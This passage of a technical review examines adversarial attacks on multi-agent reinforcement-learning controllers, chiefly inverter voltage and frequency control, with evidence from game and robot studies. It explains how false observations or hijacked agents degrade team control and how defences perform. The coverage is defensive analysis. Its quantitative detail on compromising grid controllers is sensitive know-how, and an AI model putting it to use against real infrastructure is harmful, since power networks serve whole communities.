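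In a simulated battle of ten marines against eleven, the attack split the team. Some marines met the enemy while others were still on their way, and the team spread its fire over many targets. The attack did more damage than the rival attacks in 10 of 12 simulated game and robot-movement tasks.

Li and colleagues also tested the new attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather at one place. Under the four rival attacks, the compromised robot wandered off and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine joined the compromised robot and the other eight gathered together. Li and colleagues present this as a success for the attack, and it does show that a real robot can mislead another just by moving. But the result is fairly reassuring about the risk of a compromise spreading. Robot swarms differ from power grids, but in this task, where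 each robot can see roughly what to do, most of the team ignored the compromised robot.

### False values in shared data

False messages give a compromised agent a more direct route, since they can change a teammate's action before anything has happened on the wires.

Designs that use attention can make this worse. Attention is a way for a network to decide how much each of its inputs should count. It gives message j a score sⱼ and a weight

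wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

and then adds up the messages according to their weights. The scores usually depend on the contents of the messages, so a false value may increase its own influence. With five messages of equal score, each has a weight of 0.2. If a false value raises the score of one by 3, its weight becomes 0.83 and the four true messages share the remaining 0.17. The weights must add up to 1, so the network pays less attention to the true readings as it pays more to the false one.

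Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, tested how much the effect of an attack depends on which messages it falsifies. They altered messages received by a single agent in a navigation game, two versions of a pursuit game and two of a traffic-junction game. None of these is an electricity network. The agents either shared their full observations or had learned what to send. The adversary knew the receiving agent's neural network and could estimate how strongly the agent's choice depended on each message.

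Choosing the most influential messages did at least as much damage as choosing messages at random in almost all cases. The full method, which also chose which agent to attack and when, was the most harmful in half of the 30 scenarios, and in that half it beat the other attacks by 42% on average. It generally worked better in the more complex games and against agents that shared full observations. The finding about shared observations is the most relevant to the benchmark, because its regional measurements are shared.

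These figures compare one attack with another and don't measure how much reward the teams lost. Some teams did better under attack than without it, which Standen and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were not well trained. An auditor who sees this on a feeder should fix the controller before drawing conclusions about the adversary.

### Teammates that help

The responses that an adversary exploits can also limit the damage. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests an adversary that briefly overrides one agent and then the agents most likely to help it. The tests used six StarCraft battles and, like the other game studies, provide no direct evidence about grids. QMIX teams won 98.7% of their games without interference, 69.6% when the adversary targeted single agents, and 39.4% when it also stopped the helpers.

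The second attack disables more agents, which could by itself explain why it does more harm. Lee and colleagues partly address this by comparing different choices of victims. In the two battles they examined more closely, overriding the agents nearest to the first victim did less damage than overriding those whose behaviour would have changed most in response to the attack. The helpers' responses therefore seem to matter, as well as the number of agents disabled. However, the second attack did less harm in a battle of three against three, where teams won 84.4% of the time when the adversary targeted the helpers and 72.4% when it targeted single agents.

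Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this kind of help a definition. They study agents that learn from two signals, a reward for doing the task and a cost for breaking a safety rule. Q(s, a) is the predicted future safety cost if the agents take the joint action a in state s. Let g be the list of how much Q changes per unit change in each honest agent's action. A change ν in the honest agents' actions is "cooperative resistance" if it lowers the predicted cost:

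g · ν < 0

They then show that if a small change by the compromised agents raises the cost by Δ, the honest agents have a response ν for which g · ν = −Δ, apart from an error that is small compared with the change. The main requirement is that g is not zero, so that the honest agents have some effect on the cost.

For example, if a compromised inverter on a feeder raises a bus voltage by 0.006 p.u. and an honest one can lower it by 0.03 p.u. per MVAR, the honest inverter can cancel the rise by absorbing another 0.2 MVAR. A trained policy may not choose this response, however, and the agent may not observe enough to tell that it is needed. The result also covers only small changes and leaves out the honest inverter's capacity. Zhu and colleagues prove the stronger result that honest agents must offset the added cost if they recompute their best response while staying exactly on the safety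 limit. A deployed neural policy does not recompute its best response but applies fixed weights to the current observation.

Some evidence suggests that trained agents do resist. In a simulation of six cars at a road junction, one of them compromised, a model that included resistance predicted the direction of the honest cars' next adjustments better than a model without it. The advantage was clearer when the safety cost was high. Because the comparison covered only the direction of the adjustments, it doesn't establish how much of the harm the cars removed.

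### Normal reward, rising safety cost

In the main experiment of Zhu and colleagues, six agents controlled different parts of two simulated robot hands that turn a pair of objects. This evidence also comes from robotics, not power grids. The safety cost rises by 1 at each step when one particular finger moves outside its permitted range. The adversary falsified observations by at most 0.06 per entry, and the table shows results for the version of the attack that aims to maximize safety cost. All four algorithms train agents to respect safety limits.

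| Algorithm | Reward, no attack | Reward, one agent compromised | Cost, no attack | Cost, one agent compromised | Cost, three agents compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 530.2 | 66.1 | 106.5 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 619.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 640.0 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 544.0 | 26.9 | 35.3 | 46.8 |

With one agent compromised, the safety cost rose under every algorithm while the average reward stayed the same or rose slightly, so an operator who watched only the reward would not have noticed a problem. This can happen because high-reward behaviour often lies close to the safety limit, and crossing the limit need not reduce task performance. The voltage benchmark's reward averages over all buses, so it can also fail to reflect safety violations.

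The MACPO figures deserve some caution because random noise of the same size on one agent's observations raised the cost to 95.8, most of the way to the 106.5 reached under the designed attack. The results also varied by 30 or more between runs. Under HASAC-Lag, random noise did slightly more harm than this version of the attack. The MACPO and HASAC-Lag policies seem to be fragile whether or not an adversary is present. Under MAPPO-Lag, random noise caused no safety cost, but the designed attack did.

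### What the quadratic bound means

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the harm. If the adversary compromises m agents and attacks for one step, then

extra safety cost ≤ 2·m²·ε·L·c·(p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here ε is the perturbation budget, γ is the discount factor, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The constant L is the most that a policy's action probabilities can change per unit of change in its input, and c scales the effect one agent's action can have on the cost. The limit is linear in ε and quadratic in the number of compromised agents, so it is nine times as high for three agents as for one. For attacks that last a whole episode, the limit has a further term that grows with m³·ε².

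Zhu and colleagues suggest that compromising more agents could therefore be more harmful than enlarging the perturbations. This may be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because an upper bound only limits how much an attack can raise the cost. The lower bound is the same quantity with a minus sign, so the theorem is equally consistent with an attack that has no effect or even reduces the cost. With γ at 0.99, the last term alone is 99, so the actual effect could be far below the upper bound.

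The m² comes from multiplying two worst cases. The probabilities of the joint action can change by at most m·L·ε, and changing the actions of m agents can alter the predicted cost by at most m times what one agent can do. The same assumptions allow a smaller bound. If we switch the compromised agents to their falsified observations one at a time, each switch changes one agent's action probabilities by at most L·ε, and that agent's action can alter the cost by at most B = c·(p + γ/(1 − γ)). Each switch therefore adds at most L·ε·B to the expected cost, and all m switches add at most m·L·ε·B. For one step, the worst case thus grows in proportion to m rather than m².

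The measurements fit this better. In the table, compromising three agents instead of one multiplied the extra cost by 1.6 to 3.2. The direct effects of inverters on a feeder also add up in proportion to their number.

For a single compromised agent, m is 1, so the growth rate is irrelevant and only the product L·ε remains. This product also limits how far false observations can move an inverter's action.

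### From games and robots to feeders

Unlike a marine, an inverter has a voltmeter that shows when something is wrong and which way to correct it. If the voltage is too high, absorbing reactive power is the right response whether the cause is a cloud clearing, a neighbour's washing machine switching off or a hostile inverter. Training on three years of varied sun and demand exposes an agent to many high voltages. The direct effect in Ju and Lin's 16-bus example is 0.0066 p.u., which is well within ordinary variation, so a policy that reads only its own voltage would probably respond as it normally does. A large solar unit that moves the voltage by 0.06 p.u. is more likely to expose neighbouring agents to conditions outside their training.

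Inverters also need less agreement than players in a game. Andam and colleagues argue that cooperating agents rely on consistent views of the situation. Their example is a team that must concentrate its fire on one enemy. If its members disagree about the target, they waste shots. Reactive power from different inverters adds up at each bus, so two inverters can help each other without a common plan, and one can do less if the other does too much.

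Distance also limits a compromised agent's influence. In the landmark game, every agent depends on every other agent's position, whereas an inverter on a separate branch shares little or no path with the compromised one. Even in the benchmark, where agents receive data from their whole region, each region has only 1.5 to 2.4 agents on average. The compromised agent can therefore affect most of the team only through voltages, and that effect weakens with distance.

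These are reasons to expect more absorption on a feeder than in StarCraft, but regional observations could reduce it. A benchmark agent observes its neighbours' reactive outputs as well as their voltages. In training, high voltages would mostly coincide with inverters absorbing reactive power. After a takeover, the agent may observe a high voltage next to an inverter that is injecting at full power. Each value is ordinary, but the combination may never have occurred in training. A network that had learned to treat a neighbour's injection as a sign of low voltage could then respond in the wrong direction. The benchmark's agents already did this on the 322-bus network in winter without an adversary, so the concern is plausible.

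An idle inverter close to the compromised one is the best placed to help, but training may also have taught it most thoroughly to leave the job to its neighbour. If the agents share one set of network weights, as many do, they may also make similar mistakes.

A simulation can separate these effects by running the same day several times. The first run has no adversary. In the second, the adversary controls one inverter while the others repeat their outputs from the first run, which gives the direct effect. In the third, the others respond freely. In a fourth, the compromised inverter produces no reactive power, which gives the effect of losing its contribution. If voltage control at an uncompromised bus is worse in the third run than in the second, the uncompromised agents have enlarged the disturbance, and if it is better, they have absorbed some of the disturbance. The game and robot studies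 measured how much the team lost, but none held teammates' actions fixed for comparison, so their losses of 33% or 89.6% cannot be converted into an amplification factor.

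## Simulated attacks on learned voltage controllers

Few studies attack learned voltage controllers directly. After making fixed-rule controllers oscillate, Veith and colleagues suggested that an adaptive controller, possibly a learned one, might reduce the attack's effect. Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, tested learned controllers in a microgrid and concluded that they were more resilient than conventional ones. Two studies from 2026 reached more pessimistic conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study attacked and how it measured harm.

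### A microgrid with four generators

Shereen and colleagues simulated an islanded 380 V microgrid with four generators, three lines and two loads. They compared four controllers, two of them learned, for secondary control, which corrects the voltage by shifting each generator's reference.

In the learned versions, each generator had its own agent, which observed the last two readings of the generator's voltage and frequency and set its voltage reference. The agents exchanged no data, and each received a reward only for its own generator's voltage, so this tests independent learners rather than a team with a shared reward. One set of agents learned with PPO, the algorithm behind MAPPO and IPPO. The other used A2C (advantage actor-critic), a related method without PPO's limit on how far each update can change the policy.

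The main conventional controller keeps adjusting each generator's reference until the generator's voltage reaches its nominal value and agrees with data from neighbouring generators. Shereen and colleagues call it model predictive control, or MPC, although the rule they give is a fixed feedback formula. Their fourth controller, MPC-R, adds a filter that Bidram, Poudel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Resilient and Cybersecure Distributed Control of Inverter based Islanded Microgrids*. The filter discards unusually high or low readings from neighbours. It needs a well-connected communication network, which these four generators lacked, so MPC-R used only local readings.

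The adversary could falsify each voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u., or 38 volts, and each frequency reading by up to 0.6 Hz. The permitted voltage error is large, at twice the usual limit on deviation from nominal. The adversary was itself a PPO agent, trained for 20,000 episodes on a simulated copy of the microgrid. Each episode lasted 1.2 seconds, with secondary control active for the last second.

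The table gives the largest voltage deviation (in p.u.) among the four generators, averaged over 50 episodes. The adversary falsified readings at all four generators. Each row is a controller under attack, and each column is the controller the adversary was trained against.

| Controller under attack | Attack trained on MPC | Attack trained on MPC-R | Attack trained on PPO | Attack trained on A2C |
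|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| MPC-R | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| PPO | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| A2C | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.068 |

When each attack was tested against the controller it had trained on, the voltage deviation was 0.166 p.u. for MPC and 0.048 p.u. for PPO. Both learned controllers did better than both conventional ones under every attack. Keeping the choice of controller secret would have protected the operator very little, because an attack trained only on PPO agents still moved the voltage under MPC by 0.143 p.u.

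### Why the learned controllers did better

All three attacks trained on other controllers caused larger voltage deviations when used against the PPO agents than the attack trained on those agents. The attack trained on the PPO agents moved voltages by 0.048 p.u., just inside the usual limit of 0.05. The attack trained on MPC caused a deviation of 0.066 p.u., which is 38% larger and outside the limit.

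Shereen and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the learned agents' outputs, which makes it harder for an adversary to learn which false readings work. Such randomness can hide a weakness without removing it, and here the adversary could get around it by training on a smoother controller. The measure may also have contributed, because the adversary trained to maximize total deviation over an episode, while the table records peak deviation.

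A fairer comparison uses the most harmful attack found against each controller: 0.066 p.u. for PPO, 0.089 for A2C, 0.133 for MPC-R and 0.169 for MPC. MPC's figure is then 2.6 times PPO's, down from 3.5 times. The ranking stays the same, although a better search for attacks could raise any of the four figures.

Part of the remaining gap comes from communication. MPC used neighbours' data, so a false reading at one generator could mislead others as well. If two neighbouring readings were wrong by 0.1 p.u. in opposite directions, the controller would respond to an apparent difference of 0.2 p.u. The learned agents used only local readings. MPC-R did too, so it is the better comparison, and the gap between it and PPO is a factor of two. Because the learned agents tested here did not share data, the result does not extend to those that do, such as those of Kandukuri and colleagues.

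The rest of the gap may come from the form of the controllers and not from learning. MPC and MPC-R are incremental, meaning that they keep changing the reference until the reading is right. The learned agents set the reference directly from the latest readings. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not part of the study, shows why this matters. Suppose a real disturbance would move a generator's voltage by m, and an adversary adds a steady error δ to its meter. With direct control and a loop gain of g, the voltage error v settles at

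v = m − g·(v + δ), so v = (m − g·δ) / (1 + g)

The controller removes a share g/(1 + g) of the real disturbance and shifts the true voltage by the same share of the false reading. At g = 0.5, the share is one third. An incremental controller settles only when v + δ = 0, so it removes the whole disturbance but also shifts the true voltage by the full false reading. With a single meter, neither type can distinguish a real error from a false one, so a controller that resists steady false readings also corrects steady real errors less fully.

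Two of the study's other findings fit this explanation. Harm grew roughly in proportion to the permitted error. Under MPC and MPC-R, but not under the learned agents, each extra 0.01 p.u. of error in the readings added more than 0.01 p.u. of voltage deviation. In another test, random false readings sometimes did more damage under MPC than trained attacks did under the learned agents. The random errors were always positive, between zero and the maximum, so they averaged 0.05 p.u. An incremental controller would treat that average as a real error and lower the true voltage by about the same amount. Shereen and colleagues instead take the result as further evidence of the learned agents' resilience.

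Researchers could attack a hand-designed direct controller in the same microgrid to separate the effect of learning from that of the form of control. They would also need to compare how well each controller handles large real disturbances. In the reported tests, the average load varied by up to 20% between episodes, and the load at any moment varied by up to 5% around that average. A policy might cope with such mild changes by learning a suitable fixed reference and hardly using its meter readings, which would make it very hard to mislead.

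Chen and colleagues found the opposite ranking with the same two learning algorithms. Without an attack, their PPO and A2C controllers performed about as well as model-based control on a 39-bus grid, but false data harmed the learned controllers much more. Their model-based controller calculated its commands from an approximate model of the grid's power flows, which probably limited the effect of a 5% error in demand, whereas the conventional controllers in the microgrid simply followed their meters. A controller's resilience therefore depends more on which measurements it uses and how strongly it responds to them than on whether it is learned or model-based.

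### Attacks on fewer generators

The deviations in the table are for a microgrid in which the adversary falsified readings for every agent. Shereen and colleagues also varied the number of compromised generators. In almost all cases, compromising two did nearly as much harm as compromising four, and each additional generator added less than the one before. If this pattern also holds for the first two generators, compromising one causes at least half the deviation that compromising two does, which under MPC would be roughly 0.08 p.u. or more.

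They conclude that access to a few generators is enough for a serious attack. That seems right for this microgrid, but it doesn't show that the disturbance spreads. Their measure appears to be the largest voltage deviation among the four generators, including compromised ones. If each false reading moved only that generator's own voltage, by 0.05 p.u., the largest deviation would be 0.05 p.u. whether the adversary compromised one generator or all four, and the voltage at any uncompromised generator would not change.

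Strong spreading would produce a different pattern. Suppose four generators are so close together that they share one voltage V, and each has an incremental controller that uses only its own meter. The voltage then settles where the average of the four readings is correct:

V = 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄) / 4

One meter that reads 0.1 p.u. too high lowers the shared voltage by 0.025 p.u., two lower it by 0.05 p.u. and four by 0.1 p.u. Harm would therefore grow in proportion to the number of false meters, but Shereen and colleagues found that it levelled off after two. Their result looks more like the case in which each generator mainly disturbs itself, though an adversary who varies the false readings over time could make the two cases harder to distinguish.

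The shared-voltage example also involves harm that a test recording only voltages would miss until it was too late. With one false meter, the three honest controllers keep raising their references because the voltage is low, while the compromised one keeps lowering its own. The voltage doesn't change, but the generators exchange more and more reactive power until one reaches its current limit.

### Cooperative agents on a 14-bus microgrid

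In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) studied cooperating agents that control six inverters supplying an islanded version of a standard 14-bus test network. The agents were trained with a multi-agent actor-critic method and rely on shared measurements and communication.

Taher and Sarwat tried two attacks, one that falsified measurements and one that altered the voltage references the inverters received, which is the microgrid equivalent of an action takeover. Both disrupted the agents' coordination and led to instability, although the controllers had worked satisfactorily under normal conditions. Taher and Sarwat see this as a fundamental limitation of conventional cooperative reinforcement learning.

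The takeover result alone can't show that learning is to blame. An altered reference bypasses the policy, so it does damage whether a neural network or a fixed formula calculated the original. Blaming learning would require evidence that honest learned agents respond worse than honest conventional controllers would.

It also matters how many inverters the adversary controlled, which Taher and Sarwat do not specify in their abstract. Suppose N inverters with the same droop slope n are close enough to share one voltage. If Eᵢ is the reference of inverter i and Qᵢ its reactive output, primary control gives V = Eᵢ − n·Qᵢ at each of them. Averaging over all the inverters gives

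V = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) / N − n·Q / N

where Q is the total reactive load. If an adversary raises one of six references by 0.05 p.u., the shared voltage rises by only about 0.008 p.u. before secondary control responds. If the adversary raises all six, it rises by the full 0.05. Instability after a small change to one reference would be striking evidence that the honest agents had amplified the disturbance. Instability after changes to all six would reveal nothing about honest agents, as there would be none left.

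The voltages of inverters that are further apart are less closely linked, so a compromised inverter would change its own voltage by more than the calculated amount and the voltages of distant inverters by less. The calculation still gives a rough idea of the direct effect in a microgrid.

### Attacks on distribution-network dispatch

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied distribution networks and measured harm as both power losses and overvoltage. Their agents handle dispatch, deciding how the network's controllable equipment should run, which is a broader task than voltage control.

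One version of their attack compromises a single agent. It looks for the false observation that moves the agent's action as far as possible from the action it would otherwise have taken. In the notation used earlier, it chooses δ to

maximize ‖πᵢ(oᵢ + δ) − πᵢ(oᵢ)‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attack that changes an agent's action as much as possible does not always do the most harm. If a bus is close to its upper voltage limit, a false observation that makes an inverter absorb much more reactive power helps by lowering the voltage.

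Another version of the attack pushes all the agents' actions in the same direction. On Ju and Lin's 16-bus feeder, 15 inverters that each shifted their reactive power by 100 kVAR in the same direction would move the voltage at the far end by 0.061 p.u. If each shifted in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical movement would be about 0.018 p.u. An adversary with access to many agents can therefore move the voltage much further by coordinating them, without making a larger false change at any one agent.

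Dai and colleagues report that small false changes significantly increased power losses and caused overvoltage, whether the attack was continuous or lasted a single step. Their method did more damage than random noise or the fast gradient sign method, a standard technique that computes a false input in one step from the slope of the neural network. Their abstract gives no figures for these results. Figures comparing the single-agent and all-agent attacks would be especially useful, because both ran against the same kind of system.

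Dai and colleagues' defense, gradient leveling, regularizes training by adding a penalty to the objective. As the name suggests, it aims to even out how sharply a policy's action changes with its input, which leaves fewer reachable actions where the policy was steep. They report that it effectively mitigated their attacks.

Judging by the calculation for a single meter, a policy that responds less to false readings may also respond less to real ones. This drawback could be small if leveling only spreads out a response that was concentrated in a few steep places. A test of the defense should therefore include real voltage disturbances as well as attacks.

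### Related tests on feeders

The large benchmark study by Li and colleagues includes voltage control on feeders with 6, 22 and 38 agents, but it mainly compares training methods. Other recent tests on feeders tend not to combine multiple agents with learning.

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, attacked a single learned controller on a 123-bus feeder. The controller set 20 solar inverters every hour, along with capacitor banks, tap changers and batteries. The adversary knew the controller's neural network and could shift every voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u. Chung and Zhang tested the fast gradient sign method and the stronger projected gradient descent method, which refines the false readings over 20 small steps. They simulated 50 days for each case.

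| Attack | Average daily reward | Voltage violations per hour | Readings shifted by the full 0.1 p.u. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | 0.54 | – |
| Fast gradient sign | −23.34 | 2.50 | 92.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | −19.96 | 4.53 | 43.9% |

The more refined attack shifted fewer than half the readings by the full amount, yet it caused almost twice as many violations as the other attack. It also reduced the reward less, so an operator who judged the two attacks by reward would have wrongly ranked it as the less harmful one.

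The figures are a poor guide to what one compromised inverter could do, because every false reading reached a controller in charge of the whole feeder, including tap changers that shift the voltage at many buses at once. The controller may also have been easy to attack. Even without an attack, it allowed 650 violations over the 50 days, and versions that Chung and Zhang trained under attack earned better rewards than it did even on true readings (−6.88 and −6.73).

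Similar limits apply to *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025), which tests a single learned controller for both voltage and frequency. Attacks that disrupted its measurements and commands together had severe effects, including transient instability. Large false readings completely hid the microgrid's state from the controller but were easy for operators to detect. Subtler manipulation degraded control and evaded conventional monitoring.

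*DynaTrust-VVC* (Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava, 2026) tested attacks on a system with several agents but no learned policies. Ten inverters on a 123-bus feeder followed a droop rule and adjusted their outputs using data from three neighbours each. The attacks falsified voltage readings at one or three buses for four hours. In the three-bus attack, each falsified reading was 0.035 p.u. too low, which makes a droop controller inject reactive power that the feeder doesn't need.

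With no defense, an average of 99.6% of the feeder's buses stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. during the attacks, whereas Taher and Sarwat's microgrid became unstable. The substation's nearly constant voltage is a likely reason for the difference. But learned policies might have responded differently, and the capacity of the compromised inverters also limits the harm they can do.

The average may also hide a local problem. On a feeder with 123 buses, 0.4% is about half a bus at any moment. The same average could come from brief violations at many buses, or from one household outside the limits for half of the four hours. Rafy and colleagues averaged over four attacks and all the buses, so their figure does not distinguish between these cases.

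### Spread from one agent in frequency control

The clearest recent test of whether harm spreads from one learned agent to others involves frequency control rather than voltage control. In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) divided a 39-bus grid into three areas, each with its own agent. The agents trained together with MADDPG and then acted on local observations. The adversary added random errors to measurements of the first area's frequency and the power it exchanged with its neighbours.

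Frequency control became much worse in the first area and also worsened in the other two, although their agents received true measurements. The effect lasted several seconds after the attack ended. Each agent's observation includes a running total of past errors, so the false data stayed in that total after the meters were correct again. An incremental voltage controller has a similar memory, because its output is the sum of all its past corrections.

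This shows that one agent's false measurements can disturb areas with honest agents, but not that the honest agents made the disturbance worse. Areas of a connected grid share almost the same frequency. When one area's frequency drifts, the power flowing between areas changes and pulls the others along, whatever their controllers do. Dini and colleagues did not run the attack with the honest agents' outputs held fixed, so their results don't separate this physical spread from the effect of the agents' responses. The same degree of spread is less likely on a feeder, because voltage differs from bus to bus and the physical effect weakens with distance.

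### How the studies compare

The table lists the three direct tests of multi-agent control alongside the related ones. A dash marks a detail that is not in the study's abstract.

| Study | Network | Electrical coupling | Data shared between agents | Agents compromised | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shereen and colleagues | Islanded microgrid, 4 generators | Generators set the voltage together | None for learned voltage control | Up to 4 of 4 | Peak voltage deviation |
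| Taher and Sarwat | Islanded 14-bus microgrid, 6 inverters | Inverters set the voltage together | Measurements | – | Poor regulation, instability |
| Dai and colleagues | Distribution network | Shared lines | – | One or all | Power losses, overvoltage |
| Dini and colleagues | 39-bus grid, 3 areas | Power exchange, common frequency | None in operation | 1 of 3 | Frequency deviation |
| Chung and Zhang | 123-bus feeder | Substation and shared lines | One controller receives everything | The only controller | Number of voltage violations |
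| Rafy and colleagues | 123-bus feeder, 10 rule-based agents | Substation and shared lines | Voltage and power changes | 1 or 3 of 10 | Share of buses within limits |

These measures can't be converted into one another. A reader can't tell from a peak deviation of 0.066 p.u. how many buses were outside their limits, or from a count of violations how far outside they were.

Neither Shereen and colleagues nor Dini and colleagues report an amplification factor or how harm varies with distance from the compromised generator, and the abstracts of the other two multi-agent studies mention neither measure. In Shereen's microgrid, the ratio of voltage deviation to false reading was 1.66 for MPC and 0.48 for PPO, each under its own attacks. This ratio is not an amplification factor, because it compares a true voltage with a false measurement rather than with a direct effect. These studies therefore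 give no measured amplification factor for learned controllers to compare with the factor of two found for conventional controllers on a feeder.

To measure it in a microgrid, the tester should hold the honest agents' voltage references fixed and let primary control run, then repeat the attack with those references free to change. Holding the honest inverters' reactive power fixed, as on a feeder, would be unrealistic, because the inverters must change their output within fractions of a second to keep supplying the load. Shereen's simulator could run both tests with one compromised generator and three honest ones, if the tester recorded the voltage at each generator separately.

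## Training methods that reduce the damage from a compromised agent

Most policies in these attack studies were trained with every agent working as intended. Different training might make an agent harder to mislead, or prepare the honest agents for a neighbour that works against them. The largest study of the effect of training choices is the 2025 benchmark by Li and colleagues, who ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks. Three are the Active Voltage Control networks with 33, 141 and 322 buses, and the other 15 involve robot hands, drones and road traffic.

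### Robustness and resilience

Li and colleagues separate two properties that other researchers often treat as one. Robustness is how well the agents perform while a disturbance lasts. Resilience is how well they perform after it ends, starting from whatever state it left behind. Both use the same sum of rewards:

robustness = expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, with the disturbance present throughout

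resilience = the same sum, starting from the disturbed state, with no further disturbance

A team can cope well with a disturbance but recover poorly, or the reverse. In one test, two drones given slightly false observations flew to roughly the right places but drifted off their exact targets. They reached the targets normally once the false data stopped. In another test, the drones coped with extra obstacles, but when they had to recover from a position close to the target, they accelerated too hard and overshot it.

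Resilience probably matters less on a feeder than in a drone swarm. A drone that has gone off course must fly back, but the voltages on a benchmark feeder depend only on the present loads, solar output and reactive power. When an attack ends, the agents can therefore correct their outputs at the next step, three minutes later. Recovery would be slow mainly where the controllers have started to oscillate, or where a policy keeps a running total of past errors, as Dini and colleagues' frequency controllers did.

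The study covers the algorithms MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO in which every agent has its own network. Li and colleagues trained 34 versions, changing one training setting at a time and using five random seeds for each, then tested the policies under 13 disturbances.

| What changes | How the tester chooses the change | Size, all agents | Size, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, the change that shifts the action most, or a trained adversary | 0.1 | 0.2 |
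| Actions | Random, the action with the worst rating, or a trained adversary | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Simulator settings | The worst of 50 random draws | – | – |

These sizes are hard to translate into grid terms. If an observation budget of 0.2 applied directly to a voltage reading in per unit, it would be four times the usual margin. For actions, the size is the adversary's share in a mixture with the agent's own policy, so at 0.2 the adversary in effect chooses one action in five, which is much weaker than a full takeover. But according to the study's appendix, the trained adversary controls its single victim at every step, so it is unclear how severe the harshest action test was.

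### One agent and all agents

Policies that performed better in normal operation also tended to be more robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbance grew. Good normal performance therefore offers some protection against a noisy meter, but it doesn't reliably predict how a policy will perform after an attacker takes over an agent.

Li and colleagues also report that robustness to small disturbances of all the agents did not carry over to a large disturbance of one agent. This may be because the two disturbances require different responses, even when they cause similar voltage errors. On the 16-bus feeder, if all 15 inverters shifted their output by 10 kVAR in the same direction, the voltage at the far end would move by about 0.006 p.u. If only the inverter at bus 14 shifted its output, by 100 kVAR, the voltage would move by 0.007 p.u. Every policy must resist a small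 disturbance in the first case, but training for that does not necessarily teach 14 healthy inverters to correct for a compromised one, as the second case requires.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the study's description of the two kinds of disturbance as "uncorrelated". For each pair of disturbances, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between the policies' scores under one and their scores under the other. A test then showed that these correlations depended on the number of agents disturbed. This means that the correlations differed, not that they were absent. For example, the test could detect a difference if the average correlation were 0.8 for pairs with the same number of disturbed agents and 0.6 for the rest, but a policy that did well against one disturbance would still usually do well against the other.

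The published test statistic implies 144 correlations, but the 12 observation and action disturbances form only 66 distinct pairs. The test therefore seems to count pairs twice, which makes any difference look more certain than it is. The single-agent disturbances were also twice as large as the others, so the comparison varies both the size of the disturbance and the number of agents disturbed.

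However, independent game experiments support the claim. M3DDPG, an older variant of MADDPG, trains each agent against small harmful changes to all its teammates' actions. In the experiments, one fully hostile teammate could still easily mislead agents trained this way. An operator worried about one hijacked inverter should test for a single hostile agent, whatever the correlation turns out to be.

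### Choice of algorithm

No algorithm was significantly more robust than the others overall, but MADDPG handled disturbed actions better, while MAPPO and HAPPO handled false observations better.

Li and colleagues offer a plausible reason for MADDPG's advantage. MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, so each agent learns alongside others whose actions are slightly wrong. Under MAPPO and HAPPO, the actions become more predictable as training goes on. The study attributes MAPPO and HAPPO's advantage under false observations to their central critic, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MADDPG's critics also receive every agent's observations.

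For voltage control, the choice of algorithm is less balanced than these findings suggest, because MAPPO did poorly in the original benchmark tests even without an attack. A policy that loses little performance under false observations is of limited use if it performs much worse to begin with. Comparisons of algorithms should therefore report the voltages under attack as well as the loss from normal performance.

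### Findings specific to voltage control

Most of the study's statistics pool all 18 tasks, only three of which involve voltage control. The appendices and the discussion of individual settings contain a little more about voltage control.

Parameter sharing, in which all agents use a single set of network weights, speeds up training because every agent's experience improves the same network. Across the pooled tasks, however, it often reduced normal performance, robustness and resilience. Li and colleagues explain that agents on a voltage network have different roles, which are hard to learn with shared weights. An inverter near the substation and one at the end of a branch should respond differently to the same reading. Sharing worked better in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar observations and aims. With shared weights, a false reading that misleads one agent may also mislead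 the others.

Li and colleagues also found that a smaller discount factor, combined with other good settings, helped in tasks with short episodes, including voltage control. The benchmark's usual value is 0.99, at which a reward more than five hours ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one. At 0.95, a reward one hour ahead counts for that much. The smaller value makes sense for inverters, because their present output has little effect on voltages later in the day.

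The tests of changed simulator settings are harder to interpret. For voltage control, they scale solar output and demand up or down by 30%, which is reasonable, but they also change the voltage limits. The upper limit ranges from 0.705 to 1.305 p.u. and the lower limit from 0.65 to 1.25 p.u. If the simulator draws the two independently, the upper limit falls below the lower one in about 41% of draws, and no controller can satisfy both. The worst result from 50 draws may then reflect an impossible target more than a weak policy.

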